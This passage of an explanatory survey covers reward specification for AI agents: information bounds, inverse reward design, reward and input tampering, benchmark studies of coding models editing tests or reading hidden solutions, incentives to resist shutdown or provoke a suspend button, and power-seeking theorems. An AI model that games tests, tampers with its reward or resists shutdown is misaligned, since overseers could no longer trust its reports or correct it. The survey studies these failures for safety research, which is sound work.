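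bits per pile. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If v is 1, it equals log₂(1/p), which is about 10 bits when one outcome in a thousand is safe. That matches the ten yes-or-no questions it takes to find one item among about a thousand.

The piles have no outcomes in common and safety is independent between outcomes, so the information adds up. The designer can't save bits by concentrating on some piles, because d rises more and more steeply as v increases. The proxy reward must therefore carry at least

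(1/a) × d(v, p)

bits of information about the true reward.

Suppose 0.1% of outcomes are safe, the required value is 0.5, and attainability is one in a million. Then

d(0.5, 0.001) = 0.5 log₂(500) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.999) = 4.48 − 0.50 = 3.98,

and a million piles need at least 3.98 million bits. The paper's general theorem also covers true rewards between −1 and 1. It uses a looser estimate that allows for their variance, and gives about 1.96 million bits for the same case.

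Each answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit, so a designer relying on such questions would have to answer at least four million of them. A reward that someone could state in 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, would lead to a safe outcome at most 0.24% of the time. With a million bits, the limit would be about 17%.

| Share of outcomes that are safe | Attainability of one in a thousand | One in a million | One in a billion |
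|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 737 bits | 737,000 bits | 737 million bits |
| 0.1% | 3,984 bits | 3.98 million bits | 3.98 billion bits |
| 0.0001% | 8,966 bits | 8.97 million bits | 8.97 billion bits |

The bound grows in proportion to 1/a but changes slowly with the share of safe outcomes. Most of the information specifies alternatives, because the designer doesn't know which safe outcomes the agent will be able to reach.

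Four million bits is half a megabyte, less than many photographs. For a coding agent whose outcome is a full record of future prompts, data and logs, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound counts only the bits needed to find some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to write one out in full. If 0.1% of records are safe, about 10 bits are enough to find one, however long the records are. The requirement reaches terabytes per outcome only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

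### Whether preferences have enough structure

The most important assumption is independence, which means that knowing one outcome is safe gives the designer no information about any other. The designer therefore has to deal with each one separately. Real preferences don't work this way, because a short rule like "don't break the vase" covers an enormous number of outcomes, including many that nobody has imagined.

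Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version that allows some generalisation. It groups outcomes into categories. All outcomes in a category have the same true reward, but different categories are still independent. The bound has the same form, but uses the attainability of a category instead of a single outcome. They argue that this may not reduce the bound much, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable together or not at all. If so, a category is no easier to reach than any of its members.

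The bound depends heavily on that argument. Suppose a category contains a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million. If they are all attainable in the same situations, the category's attainability is also one in a million, and the bound stays at 3.98 million bits. If they are attainable independently, the agent can reach at least one of them with probability 63%, and the bound falls to about 6 bits. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but the two bounds differ by a factor of more than 600,000.

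The number of categories also limits the bound. Every run ends in some category, so with N categories, at least one must have an attainability of 1/N or more. In the example, the bound can't exceed about 4,000 bits with a thousand categories. The multi-million-bit figure therefore requires at least a million categories that each need their own judgement. People judge new situations from a modest number of principles and experiences, which suggests that human preferences, though complicated, involve far fewer independent judgements.

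The theorem also assumes that what people want is unrelated to what the agent can achieve, and that the agent optimises perfectly. A less capable agent would find fewer of the strange outcomes that a proxy reward overrates, and the same paper proves that limited optimisation can be beneficial. The theorem's last assumption is that the designer can't correct the reward later. Marklund and colleagues suggest relaxing this in practice by letting the designer give feedback and the agent ask questions while it works.

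The theorem is best read as a warning about rewards that don't generalise. If a learned reward is reliable only near its training examples, a capable agent may be able to reach a huge number of situations where the reward is no better than a guess. The problem is worse for a short indicator reward, because it leaves out nearly everything. But the theorem doesn't show that real preferences need an impractical amount of information. That depends on how much structure they have, which the theorem takes as an input.

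### A broken vase and a catastrophe

Dividing outcomes into safe and unsafe puts a broken vase in the same category as a ruined city. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026), the same researchers, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, propose a way to tell them apart using two reference points. The baseline value is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what the designer can expect from a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which they define as the one with the shortest description in a programming language.

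With B for the baseline value and O for the orthogonal value, an agent's expected performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

V ≤ ηO + (1 − η)B.

At η = 0, having the agent is no better than having none, and at η = 1, the agent has left the world no better than an arbitrary arrangement of matter.

Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a 48-by-48 grid on which people have been moving towards a good square and will keep doing so. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which roughly 4.1 comes from the good position people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they will still make. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent whose expected value is 7.7 has done harm, but only to degree 0.013, like a robot that breaks a vase. An agent whose expected value is 0.78 has done harm to degree 0.9.

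Their more vivid example is a player of the computer game Minecraft who has spent years building a city from blocks, on a grid of a billion cells that can each hold any of 440 block types. A random arrangement of blocks would almost certainly contain no buildings or parks, so its value is close to the orthogonal value. It would still be much better than the worst case, which for a player with a phobia of spiders might be a city of giant spiders. A malicious agent would build the worst case, but the usual concern is an agent that destroys the city because it wants the blocks for something else.

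The researchers had previously measured catastrophe against the performance of a highly capable agent with an unrelated goal. They now call that definition "problematic" because it depends on what such an agent would manage to do. The new definition avoids this problem, but it uses expected performance, so a 1% chance of losing the whole city counts as the same degree of catastrophe as the certain loss of 1% of its value. A designer who regards those as very different would need to look at the range of possible results as well as the average.

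### Treating the reward as evidence

Every agent discussed so far takes its reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes an agent that treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The agent also considers how the designer arrived at that reward. Designers usually check that a reward works in the situations they have in mind, so it is informative about what they want in those situations but may be uninformative about others.

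They describe each reward by a list of weights on features, such as the number of steps taken or the amount of grass crossed. If the true weights are w*, the designer writes weights w with a probability proportional to

exp(β × the true reward the agent would earn in the training environment if it followed w).

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer a range of plausible true weights from the written ones.

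*Inverse Reward Design* uses the example of a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. The designer never thinks of lava, so the training maps contain none. Every possible weight on lava produces the same behaviour on those maps, so the written reward gives no evidence of whether lava is good or bad, even if its weight on lava happens to be zero. Suppose the robot later meets lava and considers true weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. Each step has a reward of −1. The direct route takes 6 steps and crosses one square of lava, and the detour takes 10 steps.

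| True weight on lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −16 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +10 | 4 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −16 | −10 |

A robot that is uncertain about lava's weight in the reward will still cross the lava if it maximises its average reward over the possible weights, just as it would if it took the zero weight literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, and it takes the detour.

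"Inverse Reward Design" reports tests of a cautious agent on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps added lava, which covered 5% of the ground. When the robot had a separate feature for each type of ground, the cautious agent avoided the lava, while an agent that followed the written reward often crossed it. In a second test, two sensors gave matching readings for every type of ground in training, but one of them registered lava as the target. The cautious agent went to a target that both sensors identified.

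A harder test removed the feature for lava. The robot had only 50 numbers describing each square, and the designer's reward came from examples of dirt, grass and the target. The cautious agent still avoided lava when the reward used those numbers directly. Both agents did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one square of lava for the target, which misled the agent that followed the written reward. The cautious agent's inference became harder because it had to find a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that matched behaviour planned on the labels, and estimate how uncertain that sum was.

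Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the method makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold. The method also needs a description of the world in which the true reward is a simple weighted sum. If the ground were described by its colour values, for example, there might be no such sum that distinguishes lava from everything else.

Inverse reward design is also subject to the information bound. The worst-case reward is a fixed reward that the agent calculates from the designer's reward, so under the assumptions of Marklund and colleagues the method needs just as many bits. The method works on the lava maps because preferences there have structure. A single weight covers every square of lava, and familiar ground is safe.

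An agent can get more information by asking. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, assume a person writes a reward with expectations in mind, such as which states the agent should reach and which it should never enter. The person may also be wrong about how the world works. In the paper's example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the person has mixed them up. Any reward that makes the agent press the right switch will look wrong to the person, so Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward to infer.

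The example works only if the reward depends on which switch the agent presses. A reward of 1 for ending in the safe state would succeed despite the person's mistake, because the agent would work out which switch leads there. Indicator rewards have the advantage of leaving the method to an agent that may know more about the world than the designer does, but leaving the method open also does not rule out side effects.

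Mechergui and Sreedharan's agent uses the person's beliefs about the world to work out what the written reward was meant to achieve. A state might be part of the goal if every plan the person would consider best passes through it, and might be forbidden if none of those plans does. The agent looks for a plan that respects all of these possibilities, and asks the person about particular states when it can't find one. On grids of up to 12 by 12 squares, it asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and took less than four minutes.

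A version of inverse reward design violated about one to six expectations per problem on the same grids. But Mechergui and Sreedharan left out the step that infers a range of plausible rewards, so this was not a fair test of the original method. Their own agent had an accurate model of the person's mistaken beliefs and received a correct answer to every question. With real users, it would have neither.

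## Rewards computed from sensors and tests

So far, a reward for a box in the bin has depended on whether the box is really there. In practice, a program has to infer this from something it can measure, such as the reading of a scale under the bin. A planning agent will then do whatever makes the rewarded reading most likely.

### The box and the scale

Let W be the set of states in which the box is in the bin, and M the set in which the scale reads at least one kilogram, the weight of the box. The indicator 1[s ∈ W] depends on where the box is, and 1[s ∈ M] on what the scale reads. The indicators are equal as long as the scale works and nothing else is in the bin.

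Suppose the robot has time to do only one of two things. It can put the box in the bin, which succeeds with probability 0.9, or it can rewire the scale to show one kilogram, which succeeds with probability 0.99.

| Plan | Expected reward for the box, P(W) | Expected reward for the reading, P(M) |
|---|---|---|
| Put the box in the bin | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rewire the scale | 0 | 0.99 |

A robot rewarded for the box does the task, but one rewarded for the reading rewires the scale. The second robot would do both if it had time, because it would then miss its reward only if both attempts failed, which has a probability of 0.001. The owner would still get the box 90% of the time, but could no longer rely on the scale to show when the robot had failed.

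If rewiring worked only 80% of the time, both rewards would favour the honest plan. A reward based on a reading can therefore work well for a clumsy robot and fail when the robot becomes more skilled.

Inspections can deter rewiring, but harder tasks require more of them. Suppose the owner looks into the bin after a random fraction c of runs and cancels the reward if the robot has rewired the scale. Rewiring then has an expected reward of 0.99(1 − c), which is less than the honest plan's 0.9 if c is above about 9%. If the honest plan succeeded only 10% of the time, the owner would have to inspect about 90% of runs. If the task were impossible, the owner would have to inspect every run.

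### The delusion box

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a general version of this problem. As *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) summarises it, their goal-seeking agent gets a one-off reward for reaching its goal, and the reward function uses the agent's observations to determine whether it has done so. Ring and Orseau add a delusion box, which lets the agent change its own observations. They argue that the agent will use the box because it is the quickest way to observe success.

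For example, suppose γ = 0.9, the real goal is ten steps away, and the agent could get the same observation from the box in two steps. Walking to the goal is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and using the box is worth 0.9² = 0.81 if it works. Even if trying the box ruled out walking afterwards, the agent would try it whenever it assigned the box more than a 43% chance of working.

Ring and Orseau make a similar argument about an agent that receives a reward at every step, which is always 1 with the box and averages less than 1 without it. They write their arguments formally, but *Model-based Utility Functions* notes that these arguments are not complete proofs. The arguments also don't apply to every kind of agent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that a knowledge-seeking agent may prefer the real world, because it can already predict observations from its own code.

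### Tampering with the reward and with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to interfere with a reward. An agent tampers with the reward function if it improperly changes the rule that turns information into reward, for instance by rewriting the program. It tampers with the inputs if it leaves the rule alone but gives it false information. For example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. Rewiring the scale is also input tampering. But if the robot throws a brick into the bin and the scale correctly shows the brick's weight, the robot hasn't tampered with anything, because the problem is that the designer wrote a bad rule.

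Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward function tampering with an agent that moves rocks and diamonds on a grid. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the reward program initially rewards rocks. The user corrects the program if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the program itself. An ordinary agent sets the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

One remedy, attributed to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for the agent to evaluate all future states with its current reward function. An agent planning at time k then maximises the sum of R(s_t; Θ_k) instead of R(s_t; Θ_t), where Θ_t is the reward function's settings at time t. Changing the settings no longer makes a plan look better, because the old settings still determine its score.

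This agent might still protect its current settings. If it predicts that a correction would make it collect diamonds later, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. To prevent this, the designer can have the agent plan as if its current settings would guide all its later actions. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings. In the example, the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

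Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to influence its reward function under two assumptions. The function must not directly affect the rest of the world, and the reward must depend on the state of the world, not on the function's later settings. If other agents could read the function, the first assumption would fail, and the agent might change the function to persuade them that it will cooperate.

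Another approach is to have the agent learn a reward that it cannot influence. The agent can treat the user's instructions as evidence of what the user wants, much as in inverse reward design, but the designer then has to specify how the two are related, including when the agent has tampered with the instructions. Alternatively, the agent can predict what reward the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. Both versions give the agent a reason to seek more information, which might include forcefully interrogating the user.

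To counter input tampering, Everitt and colleagues favour basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, an idea they credit to Bill Hibbard. A robot that has rewired the scale still believes the bin is empty, so it earns nothing. This requires a reward program that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, and observations that sometimes reveal whether the task is done. The agent must also have no incentive to corrupt its own model of the world. To remove that incentive, Everitt and colleagues again have the agent plan as if its current model would guide its later actions, and they assume that the model affects the world only through those actions.

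These results are about incentives in idealised models. Everitt and colleagues don't turn them into practical algorithms, which they leave to later work. They also don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward to keep working as agents become more capable.

### Readings close to a cutoff

With a hard cutoff, a narrow pass earns the full reward even if it comes from a measurement error. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 if a test rates a metal part's strength at 100 or more. The part's true strength is 98, and the test's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.

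| What the robot does | Chance of passing | Average reported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the part once | 16% | 98 |
| Tests it five times and reports the best reading | 58% | 100.3 |
| Switches to a test with a standard deviation of 10 | 42% | 98 |
| Adds 2 to every reading | 50% | 100 |
| Makes the part stronger by 2 | 50% | 100 |

The robot gains more from repeating the test than from improving the part. If its reward were equal to the reading, repeating the test would raise the reward by only about 2%, and using a less accurate test would not raise it at all. With the cutoff, a less accurate test helps a robot whose work is slightly too poor to pass, just as a riskier play helps a football team that is behind.

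Choosing among many candidates makes the problem worse. If 10 of 1,000 programs work and always pass a test, and 5% of the others pass by luck, about 60 programs pass and only 17% of them work.

### Coding models and their tests

Software developers use tests much as the robot's owner uses the scale. They want a program that works, but they measure whether it passes. To find out how often programs that pass don't work, researchers need evidence from outside those tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), for instance, trains models on a test they can exploit and uses a stricter test only to audit them.

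Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took 349 software repair tasks and 103 programming puzzles and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. They told models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by breaking these rules. When a single expected value was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks but only 2.9% of the puzzles. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that treated the tested cases specially.

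*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared pass rates on visible and hidden tests for 30 large programming tasks. The visible tests check features separately, and the hidden tests check that the same features work together, as the instructions require. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the pass rate was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible tests. The gap tended to be larger for longer programs. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

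Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it could come from honest mistakes in combining features. *Countdown-Code* (2026) avoids this problem by counting only confirmed cheating, as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues also tested a search method that always keeps the version with the best visible score. Selecting on an imperfect test might be expected to widen the gap, and this method did produce the largest gap for OpenAI's Codex, but not for another agent, OpenCode.

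Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, placed the solution and the tests in a folder within the agent's reach and automatically recorded whether the agent opened them. They ran five models on 89 tasks with different warnings:

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Don't exploit a possible leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
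|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The figures without a warning are the hardest to interpret, because a note in the folder describes the files but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read them and offered to start again. The general warning is the most realistic, because a designer who knew about a specific leak could close it. This warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models but not for Gemini.

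These rates depend heavily on the benchmark. When Roth and colleagues ran the other four models on two earlier benchmarks, the models cheated on 78–100% of the impossible tasks in *ImpossibleBench* but on at most 2% of a sample from *EvilGenie* (2025). *EvilGenie* reports far more cheating on ambiguous problems than on clear ones.

Roth and colleagues found more cheating on harder tasks, as the inspection example suggests. Zhong and colleagues found less cheating on harder tasks, but models could not pass any of their tasks honestly, even when the original version was easy. Task difficulty could therefore affect only how easily a model found a shortcut.

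Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language models to audit 3,810 passing runs on existing benchmarks. For SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, they took the tasks that every model in a comparison had passed and measured the share on which any of a model's passing runs involved deliberate cheating. This share was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for the later Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% with GPT-5.1 to 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero with GPT-6 Astra. Many of the violations involved finding the official solution in the project's version history.

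The recent fall doesn't prove that the newer models are more honest, because the runs differed in whether agents could reach the version history or the internet. These comparisons also don't show that training on test results caused the cheating, because they used models that companies had already trained.

### What reduced the cheating

Clear instructions can greatly reduce cheating. On one set of impossible puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when Zhong and colleagues asked it to pass all the tests, and 1% when they told it to stop and explain any faulty test. A similar change on the repair tasks lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the model end the attempt and ask for a human then lowered it to 9%. The same option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

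Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks, which were possible to solve. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped models from editing them, but models could still write code for the specific cases tested. Another language model, used as a monitor, caught 86–89% of the cheating on puzzles but only 42–65% on repairs.

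Blocking one way to reach a protected answer may leave another open. Luo and colleagues blocked access to a protected solution in a project's history, after which replaying the recorded command no longer worked. But one of seven new attempts found protected test material elsewhere on the machine. After they removed that copy too, no new attempt reached it and one passed legitimately. They therefore recommend running new attempts after every repair, though they tested this on only three tasks.

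### Why pass-or-fail marking rewards guessing

Pass-or-fail marking can encourage bad answers even when it is perfectly accurate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a test that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer that is right with probability p has an expected score of p, so any answer with a chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday still does better by guessing a date, which is right about once in 365 tries. Kalai and colleagues found this kind of marking in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed.

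They propose stating a confidence level t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p > t. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, which is a slip.)

If a right answer earns r, a wrong one w and "I don't know" d, the model should answer when p, its probability of being right, is above (d − w)/(r − w). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses scores of 1, −4 and 0, so the threshold is 0.8. *I-CALM* (2026) uses 1, −1 and 0.4, so the threshold is 0.7. But the right incentive isn't enough if the model misjudges p, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out about a similar rule.

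Simply telling a model the rule has had mixed results. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 frontier models that a wrong answer would lose them between 1 and 100 points. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time, even when declining every question would have scored higher. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that in a 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models declined more often as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 they all still scored worse than a model that never answered.

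Moon's experiments show that a model can decline more often without following the rule. In 12 versions of small open models, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions they declined from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that instruction, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point.

Training with penalties works better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on competition maths with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer:

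| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.89 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 0.63 | 0.35 |

Even a penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lowered the share of correct answers by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced errors further, but the model declined 34% of the problems. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to decline every puzzle. A single model trained to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt did so only weakly.

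Another option is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon took the model's assessment of each answer, corrected it with data from questions with known answers to estimate the probability that the answer was right, and kept only answers with a probability above t. At t = 0.5 this kept 46% of answers, of which 71% were right, and at t = 0.9 it kept 4%, of which 89% were right. When Moon based the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, less familiar set, the method scored worse at t = 0.75 than never answering.

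## Incentives to keep running and keep options open

An agent that rewires a scale or reads a hidden answer does limited harm if people can switch it off. But an indicator reward often gives the agent a reason to prevent them from doing so.

Suppose the broom from the cauldron example is about to start work. If it keeps running, it fills the cauldron with probability 0.9. If someone switches it off now, the cauldron stays empty. Staying on therefore adds 0.9 to the broom's expected reward, although it gets no reward for survival itself. In general, staying on adds p_on − p_off, where p_on is the highest probability of success if the agent keeps running and p_off is the probability of success if someone switches it off. If someone will otherwise press the switch with probability q, disabling it adds q(p_on − p_off).

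This incentive weakens once the goal is nearly secure. If the cauldron is full with probability 0.999 and another pail would raise that to 0.9991, staying on adds only 0.0001 to the expected reward, so a small penalty for interfering with the switch would outweigh it. Without a penalty, the broom still has a reason to interfere. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) suggests that a goal with a deadline may be safer, presumably because nothing the agent does after the deadline can help.

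Staying on has no value if the run has already ended in success or if no remaining action would help. It can also have negative value, as when Mickey would fill the cauldron himself after switching the broom off and would succeed with probability 0.95, so the broom does better switched off. The broom also does better switched off if being off is in the goal set, because p_off is then 1.

### Paying the agent to be suspended

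In the MIRI talk that uses the cauldron example, Soares considers adding a suspend button to the reward. The broom earns 1 for a full cauldron while the button is off, but once someone presses the button, it earns 1 for being suspended instead. Soares points out that this gives the broom an incentive to control the button, and that it will try to bring about whichever condition is easier to satisfy.

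*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyses a suspend button in three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Suppose the agent is a broom filling a cauldron for Mickey, who can suspend it by pressing the button. If the broom leaves the button alone, Mickey presses it with probability 0.5, and if he doesn't, the broom fills the cauldron with probability 0.9. The broom could instead hide the button, which lowers the chance of a press to 0.1, or splash water to provoke Mickey, which raises it to 0.9. Either trick takes time, so the chance of filling the cauldron if Mickey doesn't press the button falls to 0.8. If a full cauldron earns 1 and suspension always works and earns c, then leaving the button alone is worth 0.45 + 0.5c, hiding it is worth 0.72 + 0.1c, and provoking Mickey is worth 0.08 + 0.9c.

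| Reward c for being suspended | Leave the button alone | Hide the button | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

With Soares's first reward, c is 1 and the broom provokes Mickey into pressing the button, because suspension is certain to work and filling the cauldron isn't. Soares and colleagues prove that such problems arise whenever the agent can prevent or cause a press at some loss of expected reward. The agent prefers to prevent a press when c is below one threshold and to cause a press when c is above another. For the broom, these thresholds are 0.675 and 0.925. If hiding the button and provoking Mickey didn't reduce expected reward, only c = 0.9 would leave the broom with no reason to do either.

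The second version aims for exactly that value. It adds a constant θ to the reward for suspension, where

θ = max E[reward for the task] − max E[reward for suspension].

Each maximum is over the agent's available actions. Here θ = 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so suspension earns 0.9 and the broom expects the same reward whether or not Mickey presses the button. The idea of making an agent indifferent in this way goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which uses the example of a person with a finger on a detonator in case an AI turns against people.

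But the broom now has no reason to keep the button working. A press always earns 0.9, so the broom chooses its first action as if a press were impossible. If it can build a helper, and giving the helper a working suspend button would lower the chance of a full cauldron from 0.9 to 0.89, the broom leaves the button out. Soares says such a system would also approve software updates that delete references to the button as dead code. The balance can also fail if θ stays fixed while circumstances change. If the cauldron cracks and the chance of filling it drops to 0.3, suspension still earns 0.9, and the broom again has a reason to provoke Mickey.

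Soares and colleagues also doubt that penalties for deception or for blocking the button would solve the problem, because the agent would still gain from any method the penalties did not cover. They knew of no reward that met all five requirements: the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent a press, not cause one, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise do its task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports a method that can be applied to any goal and meets four of these requirements, with an extension for successors.

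### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson propose putting shutdown in the goal set. Their agent's only goal is to be shut down, but an obstacle prevents this, such as a safe that holds the shutdown button. People give the agent access to the button in return for useful work. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off, which also alerts people to its new ability. Because success shuts the agent down, it can't keep working afterward.

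An agent that seeks shutdown may still do harm before it shuts down. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that can't press its own button might cause damage so that people press it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) adds that the agent might first create other powerful systems to make sure it gets shut down. Marklund and colleagues point out that their stepping-stone problem also applies here. If the designer rewards steps towards shutdown, the agent may stay on indefinitely to keep collecting those rewards.

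Another approach removes the agent's preference between short and long runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to choose at random between run lengths and then collect as many coins as they can in the time available. Thorstad objects that these agents miss coins they could collect. In one small grid, an agent can collect more coins by extending its run from two steps to five, but the trained agent does so only some of the time, however many coins the longer run offers.

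### Counting rewards at a fork

A designer who knows the reward can compare p_on with p_off directly. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) examines the case where the reward is unknown.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to one final state, A. The right branch leads to a junction, from which the agent can go to final state B, C or D. The agent stays in whichever final state it reaches, and it maximises average reward per step over an endless run. Each of four indicator rewards equals 1 in a different final state and 0 everywhere else. Going left is optimal under the reward for A, while going right is optimal under the other three.

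Turner and colleagues generalise this with permutations. A permutation of a reward function keeps the same reward values but reassigns them among the states. For example, swapping the values of A and B turns the indicator of A into the indicator of B. A statement holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations support the statement as oppose it.

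The proof pairs each reward function that favours going left with one that favours going right. If a function favours left because it makes A strictly better than B, C and D, swapping the values of A and B gives a function that makes B the best and so favours right. Different functions that favour left become different functions that favour right, so the first group can never outnumber the second. The second group can be larger because it also includes functions that make C or D the best.

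The main theorem applies when swapping pairs of states turns the smaller set of long-run outcomes into part of the larger one, and neither set shares states with the agent's other long-run outcomes. It then guarantees that the larger set does at least as well in the count for every reward function, and strictly better for some. It does not guarantee the three-to-one majority, which comes from counting the four indicators directly.

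For indicator rewards, the size of the goal set matters too. This table counts every possible goal set among the four final states:

| Final states in the goal set | Favour right | Favour left | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that is easy to satisfy often has no reason to prefer the branch with more final states, because it is certain to succeed on either. But if each final state might not count as a success, the agent could again benefit from having more of them available.

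A result for agents that maximize average reward implies that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown if the agent could instead end up in at least two other states. Turner and colleagues apply it to Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. If there were 1,000 such outcomes, 1,000 of the 1,001 indicator reward functions would make staying alive optimal.

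Treating shutdown as a single state is a strong simplification. A broom can be switched off beside a full cauldron or an empty one, and its reward depends on whether the cauldron is full. The model leaves out this difference, so it also leaves out the case where the goal is already secure when the broom is switched off.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging the best value an agent can attain from a given state over many reward functions. Over the four indicators, with no discounting, power is 0.75 at the junction and 0.25 at A. An agent that goes right therefore seeks power in this sense, even if it wants only to reach B.

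### Optimal agents and discounting

The theorem covers optimal policies in fully observable worlds with finitely many states. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extends the results to a wide range of decision procedures that a designer can redirect towards different goals by changing a parameter. Turner also shows that the tendency becomes stronger as more power is at stake.

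Unlike average reward, discounted reward depends on how long the agent takes to arrive. At the fork, the agent can go left and reach A after one step, or go right and reach B after two. If the reward per step is 0.8 at A and 1 at B, the discounted return is 0.8γ/(1 − γ) for going left and γ²/(1 − γ) for going right, so the agent goes right only if γ is above 0.8. Turner and colleagues have a second result that covers every discount factor, but it requires the larger branch to contain a copy of the smaller one with the same timing at every step. It would apply if the path to A also passed through a junction.

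### When rewards depend on a few features

No one could write a reward function that assigns a separate value to every state of a large world, so designers usually reward a few features, such as points scored or boxes in a bin. The things to count are then those features rather than individual states.

In an example from Turner, an agent can go left, where there are two final states, or right, where there are three. If each state can have its own reward, three of the five indicators favour going right. If the reward depends only on the shape marked where the agent stands, the agent can reach a triangle by going left, or a circle and a star by going right. Two of the three shape indicators then favour going right, so the majority rises from 60% to 67%.

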